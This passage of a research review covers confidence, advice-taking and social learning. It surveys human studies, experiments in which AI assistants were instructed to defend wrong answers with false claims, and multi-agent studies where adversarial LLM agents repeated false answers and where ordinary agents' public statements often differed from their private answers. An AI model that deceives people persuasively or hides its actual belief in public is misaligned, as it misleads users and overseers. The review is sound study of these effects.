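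Pulford and colleagues varied the quality of the evidence, and confidence rose and fell with it. They did not vary confidence separately, so some of the persuasion may have come from what partners said about the evidence, such as their detailed comparisons of ears and eyebrows in the face task. The experiments show that deferring to the more confident person can work when confidence reflects knowledge and both people gain from the right answer.

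### Why advisers inflate their confidence

Many advisers earn more when clients follow their advice, even if the advice is wrong. Pulford and colleagues give the example of a used-car dealer who assures a customer that a car will last at least five more years. The dealer probably knows more than the customer, but has a reason to sound sure whether or not the claim is true.

Competition gives advisers a stronger reason to overstate their confidence. Suppose two advisers are each right 60% of the time, and clients hire whichever sounds surer. If both honestly state 60%, they split the clients. If one states 70%, that adviser gets all the clients until the other states 80%. Neither becomes more accurate, and an adviser who stays honest loses clients. Haran and Weisel cite work by Radzevick and Moore (2011) and Van Zant (2021) on advisers who inflate their confidence to gain influence, and report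 that people rely on confidence even when advisers do this.

Exaggerating confidence works for longer when clients check less often. Suppose an adviser claims 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time, and clients leave as soon as they discover an error. If clients check every claim, each stays for an average of 2.5 consultations. If they check one claim in ten, the average is 25. Paying advisers by a proper scoring rule would remove the incentive to exaggerate, but it also requires someone to check the answers.

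### What a confident error costs

According to the calibration hypothesis, confidence makes an adviser more credible only until people see that it is unjustified. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with invented court testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In one experiment, described in *The Psychologist*, participants at first found a confident witness to a car accident more credible than an unconfident one. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, participants found the unconfident witness more credible.

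This reversal can be reasonable, because a confident error is evidence about all of a witness's confident statements. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 60% chance that a witness's "95% sure" claims are right 95% of the time, and a 40% chance that they are right only half the time. The listener should expect such a claim to be right 77% of the time. After one error, the chance that the witness is the reliable kind falls from 60% to 13%, and the expected accuracy of the next such claim falls to 56%. If the listener already trusts a more cautious witness to be right 60% of the time when "60% sure", an error by that witness leaves the expected accuracy at 60%, which is now higher than the confident witness's.

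MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney (2008) proposed that people presume confidence is justified until they have evidence about it. In two experiments, participants chose between opposing witnesses to an accident. Credibility depended on whether the witnesses had been confident when right and unconfident when wrong, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed. The researchers call this "calibration", although it is closer to discrimination. The skill of judging it seems to develop with age. In *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, children aged five and six used both confidence and accuracy to judge informants, but only adults discredited those whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy.

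Price and Stone's students preferred overconfidence, while participants in the witness studies punished it. Sah and colleagues suspected that this was because the witness studies made it easier to compare confidence with accuracy. In their first study, 184 people received feedback on each of the first five photographs. Each person had one of four fictional advisers, who stated either about 95% or about 30% confidence and was either right or wrong all five times. The wrong answers were off by two to four weight ranges. Participants knew that the adviser had seen a full-body photograph and so had better information than they did.

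When participants received free feedback on advisers' accuracy, confidence helped the accurate advisers, while the confident but inaccurate ones received low credibility ratings. In a second study, participants either could not learn how accurate the adviser had been or had to pay to find out, and confident advisers were influential regardless of accuracy. Participants were also less interested in buying performance data on more confident advisers.

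The clients in the earlier example checked at a fixed rate, but in the second study a more confident adviser made people check less. An adviser who exaggerates their confidence could therefore gain influence and also delay the discovery of errors.

Five answers in a row that were all right or all wrong are also an unusually clear signal. An adviser who states 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time will get at least one of five answers wrong in 92% of cases. That falls to 56% for an adviser who is right 85% of the time, and to 23% for one who is right 95% of the time. Even a client who learns whether each answer was right may need many answers to detect mild overconfidence.

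### Learning about an adviser without feedback

People who get no feedback can still assess an adviser by comparing the adviser's answers with their own. Pescetelli and Yeung (2019), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that this works best when people are sure of their own answer. If someone is 80% sure and well calibrated, an adviser who gives the opposite answer has a 20% chance of being right. If they are only 55% sure, the adviser's chance is 45%, so the disagreement is weak evidence about the adviser's ability.

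Suppose the judge is right with probability a, the adviser is right with probability b, and they err independently on a two-option question. They agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

A judge who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80%-accurate adviser on 62% of questions and with a 60%-accurate one on 54%. Both rates understate the adviser's accuracy, but the more accurate adviser still has the higher rate. On questions where the judge is right 95% of the time, the rates are 77% and 59%. The gap grows from 8 points to 18, so agreement on those questions is a much better guide to which adviser is more accurate.

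The researchers tested the idea on 46 people who judged which of two boxes contained more dots. After answering, each participant heard one of four virtual advisers say either "I'm sure" or "I think". Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. In each pair, one adviser was always right when sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to accuracy. All four said "I'm sure" equally often, so nobody could do well just by trusting the most confident adviser. Half the participants heard a tone after each wrong final answer, and the other half got no feedback on individual trials.

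Participants gave more weight to accurate advisers and to those whose confidence was informative, with no reliable difference between the groups that did and did not receive feedback. Without feedback, participants' explicit trust ratings were also higher for these advisers, but neither the effect of accuracy nor that of informative confidence was statistically significant. Confident advice moved both groups more than tentative advice did. In the group without feedback, there was no clear sign that this effect was smaller for advisers whose confidence was uninformative.

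A second experiment, with another 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. Advisers no longer expressed different levels of confidence. Each was right either 80% or 60% of the time and, independently, agreed with the participant either 80% or 60% of the time. One adviser was less accurate but agreed often because it tended to share the participant's errors, and another was more accurate but disagreed often because it tended to be right when the participant was wrong.

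For a participant who is right 70% of the time, agreement from the adviser who was more accurate but agreed less often should raise confidence to 92%. Agreement from the less accurate adviser should lower it slightly, to 69%, because that adviser agreed a little more often when the participant was wrong. Without feedback, trust ratings depended on how often advisers agreed with participants and showed no effect of accuracy. The weight people gave the advice depended on both agreement and accuracy, but more on agreement. With feedback, accuracy affected trust ratings much more, but people still preferred advisers who agreed with them.

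Pescetelli and Yeung (2021) conclude that people can learn about advisers without feedback when errors are independent, but that shared errors distort their trust. Koriat's misleading questions produce shared errors of this kind. Someone who is confident that Sydney is the capital of Australia will meet many people who agree, and will lose trust in the person who correctly says Canberra.

### AI assistants that are always right or always wrong

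Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, studied the same problem in conversations with language models. They varied how often the assistant was right but not how confident it sounded. The results therefore show how people respond to an assistant's track record, but not whether a hedging assistant would have persuaded fewer people.

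In all four experiments, participants answered 30 difficult two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each and answered again. The researchers told the adviser which answer to defend and allowed it to make false claims. Over the first four conversations, the adviser defended the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer.

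The table gives the percentage of participants who switched to the adviser's answer in that fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Adviser | Participant's initial confidence | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Low | Yes | 95 | 80 | 61 |
| 2 | GPT-4.5 | Low | No | 90 | 88 | 89 |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | High, and right | Yes | 67 | – | 21 |
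| 3 | GPT-4.5 | High, and right | No | 38 | – | 48 |
| 4 | GPT-5 | High | Yes | 90 | 55 | – |
| 4 | Another participant | High | Yes | 51 | 45 | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the right answer after every conversation with the assistant. They learned from this, and rated the assistant 2.5 out of 7 for how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life. But after seeing it fail four times, 61% still switched to its answer on the fifth question. That question was the one they had been least sure about among either those they had got right or those they had got wrong, with the group chosen at random, so many had little knowledge to help them resist. The conversation raised their average confidence on it from 21% to 76%, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

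The second experiment, with 128 students, removed the feedback, and the effect of the assistant's past accuracy disappeared. The assistant persuaded 89% of participants when it had been wrong four times and 90% when it had been right four times, even though participants noticed that the reliable assistant had made fewer errors.

The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. Some talked with the assistant, and others saw only a one-line message giving its answer. This time, the fifth question was one that participants had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%, and the assistant always argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who received feedback, the assistant persuaded 67% if it had been right on the earlier questions and 21% if it had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

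In this case, 67% of participants gave up a correct answer they had been very sure of, because they trusted an assistant that had earned their trust on other questions. They had learned from feedback how reliable the assistant had been, and relying on that record misled them once its behaviour changed. A false claim can do more damage when it comes from an assistant with a good record than from one with a bad record.

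One-line messages were less persuasive than conversations, but a record of being right made them more persuasive too. With feedback, 25% of participants followed the messages that had been right before and 6% followed those that had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People may therefore have learned whether the assistant's answer was a useful clue without building trust through conversation.

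The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers, using adults recruited online and giving them feedback throughout. Across all five conversations, 83% of participants agreed with GPT-5 by the end and 65% agreed with the human. A good record raised GPT-5's success at persuading participants in the last conversation from 55% to 90%, but made no clear difference for humans. The human advisers often knew little about the answer they had to defend. Even when defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. Their poor explanations may have cancelled out the benefit of a good record.

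People tended to trust GPT-5 from the start. Among participants who disagreed with it in their first conversation, 83% switched to its answer, compared with 50% for a human adviser. After it had given four correct answers, 90% switched, which was not clearly higher than 83%. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models starts high and is "lost rather than gained". Tenney's group found a similar presumption for confident witnesses.

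Participants who knew the right answer were somewhat harder to mislead. In the pooled conversations where the adviser's past accuracy could not affect the comparison, language models arguing for true answers had almost no advantage over those arguing for false ones when the participant was 50% confident. At 90% confidence, true answers were about 17 percentage points more persuasive. But participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy on these questions, since 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

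That helps explain why people without feedback learned so little. The researchers chose the first four questions so that each participant had been confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two. A perfectly reliable assistant and a perfectly unreliable one therefore each agreed with the participant twice, so participants couldn't use agreement to tell them apart. The result doesn't refute Pescetelli and Yeung's proposal, because the design removed the signal that people would need. The signal would still have been weak on a random selection of the confident answers, because a perfect assistant would have agreed with 55% of them and an always-wrong one with 45%.

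Participants resisted false claims more than true ones in the earlier conversations. In the third experiment, without feedback, the assistant persuaded 81% of those who disagreed with it when it argued for a true answer and 48% when it argued for a false one. But rejecting a claim did not make them more sceptical of the assistant later. They may have been sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

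People who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, the opposite of the tendency in Price and Stone's third experiment. People who rated their own expertise higher were no harder to persuade. An assistant that flattered the participant in its first message was more likely to succeed, but the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have been the cause.

Participants were not paid for accuracy and had all five conversations in one sitting. With more at stake, they might have checked their reasoning more carefully. The assistants were deliberately deceptive when they were wrong, whereas an assistant making an honest mistake might give clearer signs of doubt.

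### What AI advice does to the user's own confidence

Checking advisers against one's own confident answers depends on that confidence being informative, and AI advice can raise that confidence. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip or a staff retreat. In one study, 200 people could choose whether to see a plan from ChatGPT. In another, the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to see one or not. They had removed an important step from each AI plan.

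Seeing the advice made people more confident in both the AI system and themselves. Those who chose or relied on the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they did not check the advice thoroughly and missed key information. The added confidence in the system therefore did not depend on feedback about the quality of its plan. Someone who later used that confidence to judge the system would be relying partly on the system's own influence.

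An AI system can also express doubt in its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, explanations that did this brought readers' trust closer to the model's accuracy. This helps only if the system's internal confidence is a reasonable guide to its accuracy, and readers still have no independent way to check a system that sounds sure when it is wrong.

### Advice from several AI systems

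Asking more than one AI system provides such a check if their errors differ. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, gave participants one, three or five AI advisers. Participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater wanted to meet a partner again. Each adviser was a simple statistical model that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o turned its reasoning into a short explanation. Participants could see how many advisers agreed, but the advisers did not state their confidence.

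People were right about 64% of the time before seeing advice. On the income task, average accuracy after advice was 70.6% with one adviser and 73.7% with three. On the dating task, median accuracy after advice was 64% with one adviser and 68% with three. Three advisers were not clearly better than one for predicting reoffending, and five were not significantly better than one on any task. If the advisers had erred independently, a majority of three would have been right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. But all the advisers had learned from the same 500 cases, so they probably shared many errors.

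Agreement among the advisers strongly affected whether people changed their minds. The table covers people who had three advisers and initially disagreed with most of them. Beneficial revision is the percentage who switched when the majority was right, and harmful revision is the percentage who switched when it was wrong.

| Task | Beneficial revision, unanimous advice | Beneficial revision, split advice | Harmful revision, unanimous advice | Harmful revision, split advice |
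|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90 | 46 | 79 | 40 |
| Reoffending | 54 | 31 | 58 | 25 |
| Dating | 59 | 37 | 68 | 35 |

A single dissenting adviser roughly halved how often people changed a right answer to a wrong one, but also kept many people from correcting their own errors. When people had initially disagreed with the majority, their final answers were right 53% to 57% of the time after unanimous advice and 47% to 51% after split advice. So although Tsuchiya and Baba describe the response to unanimous advice as overreliance, following it did not make these people less accurate overall.

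With five advisers, people became more accurate when four agreed and one dissented, but not when the advisers split three to two. Some participants said they treated the advice as a vote. Others felt pressure to go along with the majority, and one wrote that hearing the same opposing view repeatedly made it seem more likely to be correct.

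## What happens when confident claims pass through a chain or a network?

Asking several advisers is a weaker check if they have listened to one another before answering. When people see each other's conclusions but not the evidence behind them, the group's answer can fail to reflect most of what its members know, even if everyone is honest and reasons correctly. Economists have studied this problem since the early 1990s.

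### How a cascade starts

In an information cascade, each person does best to ignore their own evidence and copy the people before them. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, explain this with a simple model. People decide in turn whether a claim is true, starting from even odds. Each has a private clue that points to the right answer, say, 70% of the time, independently of the other clues. Each sees the earlier choices but not the clues behind them. When the evidence is evenly balanced, people follow their own clue.

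1. Ann goes first and follows her clue, so her choice reveals it.
2. If Bob's clue agrees with Ann's choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two clues cancel out and he follows his own. His choice therefore reveals his clue too.
3. If Ann and Bob both chose "true", Carol knows of two clues for "true". Even if hers points to "false", the count is two to one, so she chooses "true" either way.
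4. Carol's choice reveals nothing about her clue. Dan is then in the same position as Carol, and so is everyone after him.

If Ann and Bob disagree, their clues cancel out and Carol starts over. Ann and Bob are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Every later pair that starts over has the same odds, so the chance that the cascade is wrong is 0.09/0.58, or about 16%.

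Even if a thousand people follow Ann and Bob, their agreement is only as strong as two clues, which give odds of 5.4 to 1. If the first 25 people had pooled their clues, the majority would have been right 98% of the time. The order of the clues also matters. If the first four point to "true", "true", "false" and "false", everyone chooses "true", but if the order is reversed, everyone chooses "false".

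A cascade contains so little evidence that one new public clue of ordinary quality can break it. But people may not realise how little there is. *Network structure and naive sequential learning*, by Dasaratha and He, studies people who wrongly believe that everyone before them acted on private information alone. After seeing ten identical choices, someone who makes that mistake would put the odds that the choice is right at about 4,800 to 1, and could sincerely claim to be more than 99.9% sure.

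### What stated confidence adds

The cascade would not happen if each person honestly stated how likely they think the claim is. Carol chooses "true" whatever her clue, but her belief in the claim is 93% if her clue supports it and 70% if it doesn't. If she states that number, Dan can work out her clue. Every clue then becomes public, and the group's belief gets closer to the truth as more people speak.

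This requires a fine enough scale. In a model by Bikhchandani and colleagues, people choose from evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1, and their penalty is the squared distance from the truth, as in the Brier score. If the only options are 0, 0.5 and 1, Ann does best to say 0.5, with an expected penalty of 0.25 instead of 0.30 for the extreme her clue favors. She says 0.5 whichever way her clue points, so nobody learns from her, and everyone else says 0.5 too. With five options, she would say 0.25 or 0.75 and reveal her clue. If clues are right only 51% of the time, even 49 options leave everyone at or near the middle.

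Exaggeration destroys information in much the same way. If everyone claims to be 95% sure of whichever answer they choose, listeners who know about this habit learn only the choice, so the risk of a wrong cascade is again 16%.

Listeners who take the claims at face value do worse. Ann's "95%" means odds of 19 to 1 that her answer is right. Even if Bob's clue points the other way, he puts the odds at 8 to 1 in her favour, so he agrees with her and also says "95%". Everyone copies Ann, so the group is wrong 30% of the time.

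A single exaggerator does less lasting damage. If only Ann exaggerates and everyone after her honestly reports their resulting belief, the later clues still become public, and the group turns against Ann's answer once the later clues against it outnumber those for it by four.

Ann doesn't need to exaggerate much if people can see only each other's choices. If others believe that her clue is even slightly better than theirs, Bob and everyone else copy her. Bikhchandani and colleagues call someone in Ann's position a "fashion leader". They note that judges in the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept the most respected judges from swaying the rest.

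### When does it help to underrate others?

The 16% figure assumes that people follow their own clue in a tie. If they toss a coin instead, Bob sometimes copies Ann against his own evidence, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises to 25%.

If Bob slightly overestimates how reliable his own clue is, he always follows it when it conflicts with Ann's choice. If everyone else knows this, his choice reveals his clue to them. The chance of a wrong cascade then falls from 25% to 19%, although Bob's own choices are no more accurate than before.

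Bernardo and Welch (2001), in *On the Evolution of Overconfidence and Entrepreneurs*, argue that overconfident people, whom they call entrepreneurs, can benefit a group by ignoring the herd and so revealing private information. But entrepreneurs also make more mistakes and die more often. The best proportion of entrepreneurs balances these effects and depends on the size of the group, how overconfident the entrepreneurs are and how accurate private information is.

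In this model, overconfident people give their own evidence too much weight when choosing. This helps because others do not overrate that evidence. If Bob announced that his clue was 95% reliable and the others believed him, Carol and everyone after her would copy him and be wrong 30% of the time.

*The Hazards and Benefits of Condescension in Social Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result for people who misjudge the quality of others' information. In its model, an endless line of people choose one after another, and each again sees only the earlier choices. Here, private evidence varies in strength, and occasionally someone has evidence strong enough to overturn a herd of any length.

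The outcome depends on how rare such evidence is. In the model, the chance that someone's own evidence leaves a given answer with a probability of q or less is roughly proportional to q raised to the power α when q is small. A higher α, called the tail exponent, means that very strong evidence is rarer. If α is 1, evidence that leaves an answer with at most a 1% chance is a tenth as common as evidence that leaves it with at most a 10% chance. If α is 2, it is a hundredth as common.

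Let β be the exponent that people attribute to everyone else. People underrate their peers if β is greater than α and overrate them if it is smaller. Whenever the two exponents differ, the outcome depends only on the gap, β − α:

- If the gap is between 0 and 1, everyone from some point on chooses correctly, and the expected number of wrong choices is finite.
- If the gap is negative, a permanent wrong herd can form.
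- If the gap is 1 or more, no herd lasts, and people go on choosing both answers for ever.

The proof compares how fast a herd gains credibility with how often strong contrary evidence arrives. After n identical choices, people give the rejected answer a probability of roughly 1/n^(1/β). Only someone with stronger evidence than that will break the herd. Ignoring constant factors, the chance that the next person has such evidence is

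against a right herd: 1/n^((α + 1)/β)

against a wrong herd: 1/n^(α/β)

If the power of n is greater than 1, these chances add up to a finite total over the whole line, so the herd may last forever. If the power is 1 or less, the total is infinite and someone is certain to break the herd. The table shows the case where α is 2.

| Exponent attributed to peers (β) | Chance of breaking a right herd | Chance of breaking a wrong herd | Herds that can last |
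|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (overrated) | 1/n³ | 1/n² | Right and wrong |
| 2.5 (slightly underrated) | 1/n^1.2 | 1/n^0.8 | Right only |
| 4 (greatly underrated) | 1/n^0.75 | 1/n^0.5 | None |

People who judge their peers correctly also end up with the right answer in this model, but the expected number of mistakes is finite only if α is less than 1. If people slightly underrate their peers, it is finite for any α. Each person who underrates others makes a worse choice than they could have, but reveals more to the people who follow. Arieli and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 13 experiments in which people gave others' choices less weight than would have earned them the most. The low weights that Bailey and colleagues found in advice-taking would hurt the person taking the advice, but a similar habit could benefit a long chain.

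People in the model see each other's choices but never hear stated confidence, so applying the theorem to confident claims requires interpretation. It can be read as a warning against taking such claims at face value, because someone who believes every claim of near-certainty will think that very strong evidence is common, which amounts to attributing too low an exponent to others. The theorem also assumes that everyone misjudges their peers in the same way. Because it concerns an endless line of people, it gives no ideal discount for a group of seven, for example.

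### Repeated averaging

People in a network can also talk repeatedly and revise their opinions each time. In DeGroot's 1974 model, each person replaces their estimate in every round with a weighted average of the estimates they hear, usually including their own. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and opinions don't keep oscillating, the group converges on

consensus = s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + sₙxₙ

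where x₁ to xₙ are the initial estimates and s₁ to sₙ are each person's influence, which add up to 1.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, asked when this consensus is accurate. They assumed that each initial estimate equals the truth plus independent error that averages zero. The consensus approaches the truth as the group grows if and only if the most influential person's influence shrinks towards zero.

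Suppose people are estimating the distance between two cities, and each initial estimate has a typical error (standard deviation) of 100 km. The table compares a group in which everyone has equal influence with one in which a single member has half the influence and the others share the rest equally.

| Group size | Typical error, equal influence | Typical error, one member with half |
|---|---|---|
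| 11 | 30 km | 52 km |
| 101 | 10 km | 50 km |
| 10,001 | 1 km | 50 km |

With 10,001 people, the others' errors almost cancel out, but half of the one member's error remains. Adding more people can't remove it.

A member can gain that much influence without anyone deferring to them completely. If each follower gives the leader a weight of 20% in every round, and the leader gives the followers a combined weight of 20%, the leader ends up with half the influence. If the leader never changes their opinion, everyone eventually adopts it, even if followers give it a weight of only 1%.

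Confidence can enter this model through the weights. Golub and Jackson describe a version in which people weight others by how precise they believe each person's information is, correctly or not. Precision is the inverse of the error variance, so someone who convinces others that their typical error is half as large as everyone else's gets four times the weight. The weights stay fixed, so people don't learn that they have overrated someone. They also count the same information again when it comes back to them through others.

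A small group can have the same effect as a single leader if everyone in the network gives it some attention, even indirectly, and that attention doesn't fade as the network grows. How quickly the members agree is unrelated to whether they converge on the truth.

### Network shape and self-weighting in groups of language models

Language models do not have to follow any of these rules, so researchers have tested them directly. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* used groups of seven agents to judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had reviewed in 2025. The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all now old. In each round, agents read their neighbours' verdicts, confidence and reasons, and then stated their own. A formula combined these statements into each agent's official verdict:

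score for "false" = (w × own confidence if own verdict is "false" + (1 − w) × total confidence of neighbours who say "false") / (w × own confidence + (1 − w) × total confidence of all neighbours)

The verdict is "false" if the score is at least 0.5. An agent's share of the total depends on how many neighbours it has, as well as on the self-weight w. With w at 0.75 and everyone equally confident, an agent's own verdict counts for 60% of the total if it has two neighbours and a third if it has six.

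The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy in a ring, in a complete network where every agent hears from every other agent, and in a star where a central agent decides after one round. GPT-4o alone was right 70% of the time.

| Self-weight | Ring, two neighbours | Complete network | Star |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 74% | 69% |
| 0.25 | 73% | 77% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 82% | 77% |
| 0.75 | 79% | 85% | 82% |
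| 1 | 78% | 80% | 77% |
| No formula | 71% | 76% | 71% |

A self-weight of 0.75 usually worked best for the other models too. This resembles the benefit of mildly underrating peers, although the theorem assumes an endless line of agents and this experiment had seven who talked repeatedly. Even with a self-weight of 1, the agents weren't isolated, because they still read their neighbours' reports before stating a verdict. The comparison without the formula removed both the self-weight and the confidence scores, so it can't show how much the confidence scores contributed.

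Denser networks were more accurate on average and agreed sooner. At a self-weight of 0.75, GPT-4o groups took 5.1 rounds to agree in the ring network and 3.4 in the complete network. But denser networks and lower self-weights also produced more wrong answers that agents held with high confidence, which is consistent with early mistakes spreading.

When a central agent decided, the result depended mainly on that agent's ability. A GPT-3.5 central agent was right 77% of the time when half of its advisers used GPT-4o, while a GPT-4o central agent was right 82% of the time when half of its advisers used GPT-3.5. In every mixed group tested, the central agent agreed more often with advisers that used its own model.

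### Do language models average their opinions?

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured how eight small open models (0.5 to 9 billion parameters) respond to a single peer. Each model saw a conversation in which it appeared to have stated its level of belief in a claim and then heard a peer's level. Dhayalkar read the model's revised belief from its token probabilities and calculated what share of the gap between the two levels it had closed, which is the same ratio as the weight of advice.

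When a model and its peer clearly disagreed, 5% to 24% of revisions moved away from the peer, depending on the model, which averaging can't produce. Models also tended to drift up or down in a way averaging would not predict, and small drifts accumulated over many exchanges.

Dhayalkar then used these measurements to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. Populations based on four of the eight models came to believe common myths, such as the idea that goldfish have a three-second memory. Network connectivity explained almost none of the variation in final belief. In groups of 12 real agents, changing the network's shape moved the final belief in false claims by at most 11 percentage points, while changing the model moved it by up to 82 points.

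Confident wording had no consistent effect on average belief. Simulated populations based on Qwen2.5-3B ended with an average belief of 30% when all the messages were assertive and 61% when all were hedged. For the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B, the figures were 95% and 87%. These averages combine different kinds of claim, so they don't show which wording led to more accurate beliefs.

The simulations also included agents who never moved from 95% belief in a claim. The population's average belief moved by at most 15 points. It would have moved much further if the other agents had each averaged their belief with that of one randomly chosen neighbour in every round. In that case, making 10% of agents immovable would have raised the others' average belief from 50% to about 85% over the 30 rounds.

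The committed agents mostly prevented agreement. Dhayalkar counted a population as agreeing if the standard deviation of its beliefs was below 0.12. With 10% committed agents, the share of runs that reached agreement fell from 100% to zero for Llama-3.1-8B and from 91% to 17% for Qwen2.5-3B. Some of this drop may result from how agreement was measured. If the standard deviation includes the committed agents, a population with 10% of agents fixed at a belief of 0.95 and the rest at exactly 0.5 has a standard deviation of 0.135, which is above the cutoff.

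### When a few agents repeat a false claim

Committed agents had much more influence in an experiment from *Believed but Not Said* (Huang, Zou and colleagues, 2026). Ten agents spent 16 rounds discussing a factual question, such as who wrote the novel *The Kraken Wakes*. Depending on the run, none, one or three of them kept arguing for the same plausible false answer. After each round, the researchers privately asked each of the other agents for its answer.

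Averaged over six models and three sets of questions, 0.6% of agents ended with the false answer when there was no adversary, 44.8% when there was one, and 60.5% when there were three. The researchers chose questions for which a screening model rarely gave the false answer on its own, so the agents had almost certainly picked it up from the discussion.

Agents' public statements often did not reflect their private answers. With three adversaries, agents that still gave the right answer in private publicly rejected the false one in only 61.9% of their turns. In most of the others, they ignored the claim or treated it as plausible. Agents that had adopted the false answer publicly endorsed it in only 34.3% of their turns. Overall, once ordinary agents had heard an adversary, they gave the false answer in private after 51.6% of their turns but endorsed it in public in only 19.7%.

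As in a cascade, public statements didn't reveal what individuals knew. People in a cascade ignore their private clue because the earlier choices outweigh it, but many of these agents still believed the right answer and didn't argue for it. When the researchers asked agents for their own view instead of one based on the discussion, 86% of the false answers remained, so most agents were not just reporting what the group had said.

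Agents that adopted the false answer also seemed to spread it to others. With three adversaries, an agent that did not yet hold the false answer had a 9% chance of adopting it in a given round if no other ordinary agent had done so, and a 66% chance if at least five had. Some of this increase may come from differences between questions, because a false answer that at least five agents have adopted was probably easier to believe to begin with.

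### Why do the results differ?

Much of the difference may come from how often agents hear from committed agents. In Dhayalkar's simulations, each agent hears from one neighbour per round, so if 10% of agents are committed, an agent hears from a committed one about three times in 30 rounds. In Huang and colleagues' discussions, every agent hears every message, so a single adversary can repeat the claim to everyone 16 times.

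The number of repetitions seems to matter more than the adversary's share of the conversation. Huang and colleagues paired one adversary with one ordinary agent, so that the adversary wrote half the messages, and compared this with groups of ten, where it wrote a tenth. On the same questions, 45.6% of the ordinary agents in the pairs ended with the false answer, compared with 39.3% in the groups, but this difference could be due to chance.

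Repetition is also more likely to persuade agents that remember it. The agents in Huang and colleagues' study saw the previous five rounds of discussion, including any arguments. In Dhayalkar's simulations, agents based each revision only on their current belief and one peer's number, with no memory of earlier messages.

The two studies also measured different things. An average belief that rises by 15 points could mean that every agent became slightly more convinced or that 15% of agents changed their minds completely. Huang and colleagues counted only agents that gave the false answer. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* had no adversaries, so its confident errors came from the agents themselves.

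Sometimes the rule for revising beliefs determines the result. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, stored each agent's belief outside the language model and updated it with a fixed formula. The model only wrote and interpreted the messages. A committed minority of 5% to 40% pulled the majority steadily towards its view, with no tipping point, but the formula made one impossible.

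The messages still introduced errors. When agents readily accepted the messages they received, groups that began with an average belief of 50% ended at 50% with GPT-5.4, 15% with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1% with Llama 4 Scout. Writing and interpreting each message had shifted opinions slightly in one direction, much like the drift Dhayalkar measured.

Models also differ in how much opposition they withstand. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, found that Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o-mini changed its answer even when only a minority did. Knowing more answers doesn't necessarily make a model more resistant. On one of Huang and colleagues' question sets, Tencent's HY3 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B each knew 85% of the answers before the discussion. With three adversaries present, HY3 agents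 ended with the false answer on 25% of the facts they had known, compared with 80% for GPT-OSS-120B agents.

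## How well does a language model's stated confidence track correctness?

The voting formula in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* uses each agent's stated confidence without correcting it, and so does any agent that defers to a more confident peer. Both approaches can work only if models are more confident when they are right. How closely confidence tracks correctness depends on the model, the questions and how researchers obtain the confidence figure.

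### Three ways to get a confidence figure

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for it. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models to give a whole number from 0 to 100 after each multiple-choice answer, where 25 means a random guess among four options. This works with any model, but the number is generated text like the rest of the answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that training teaches a model how people express certainty, rather than how often people who express it turn out to be right. Stated figures also tend to cluster on a few round numbers and can shift when the prompt changes.

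Researchers can instead read the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens of its answer, which are the words and parts of words it generates one at a time. The measure in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) is the average of their logarithms. For an answer of L tokens, that is

average log-probability = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L

Averaging token probabilities makes long answers comparable with short ones, but it can hide doubt about a key detail. Suppose a model writes a 20-token sentence about a battle, assigning 30% to the year and 99% to each of the other 19 tokens. The geometric mean is 93% per token, despite the low probability of the year. Token probabilities also depend on wording. If a model assigns nearly all its probability to one answer but is equally likely to write it as "NYC" or "New York City", each version gets only about half. And if a model reasons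 before it answers, the final answer may get a probability near 100% just because the reasoning has already stated it.

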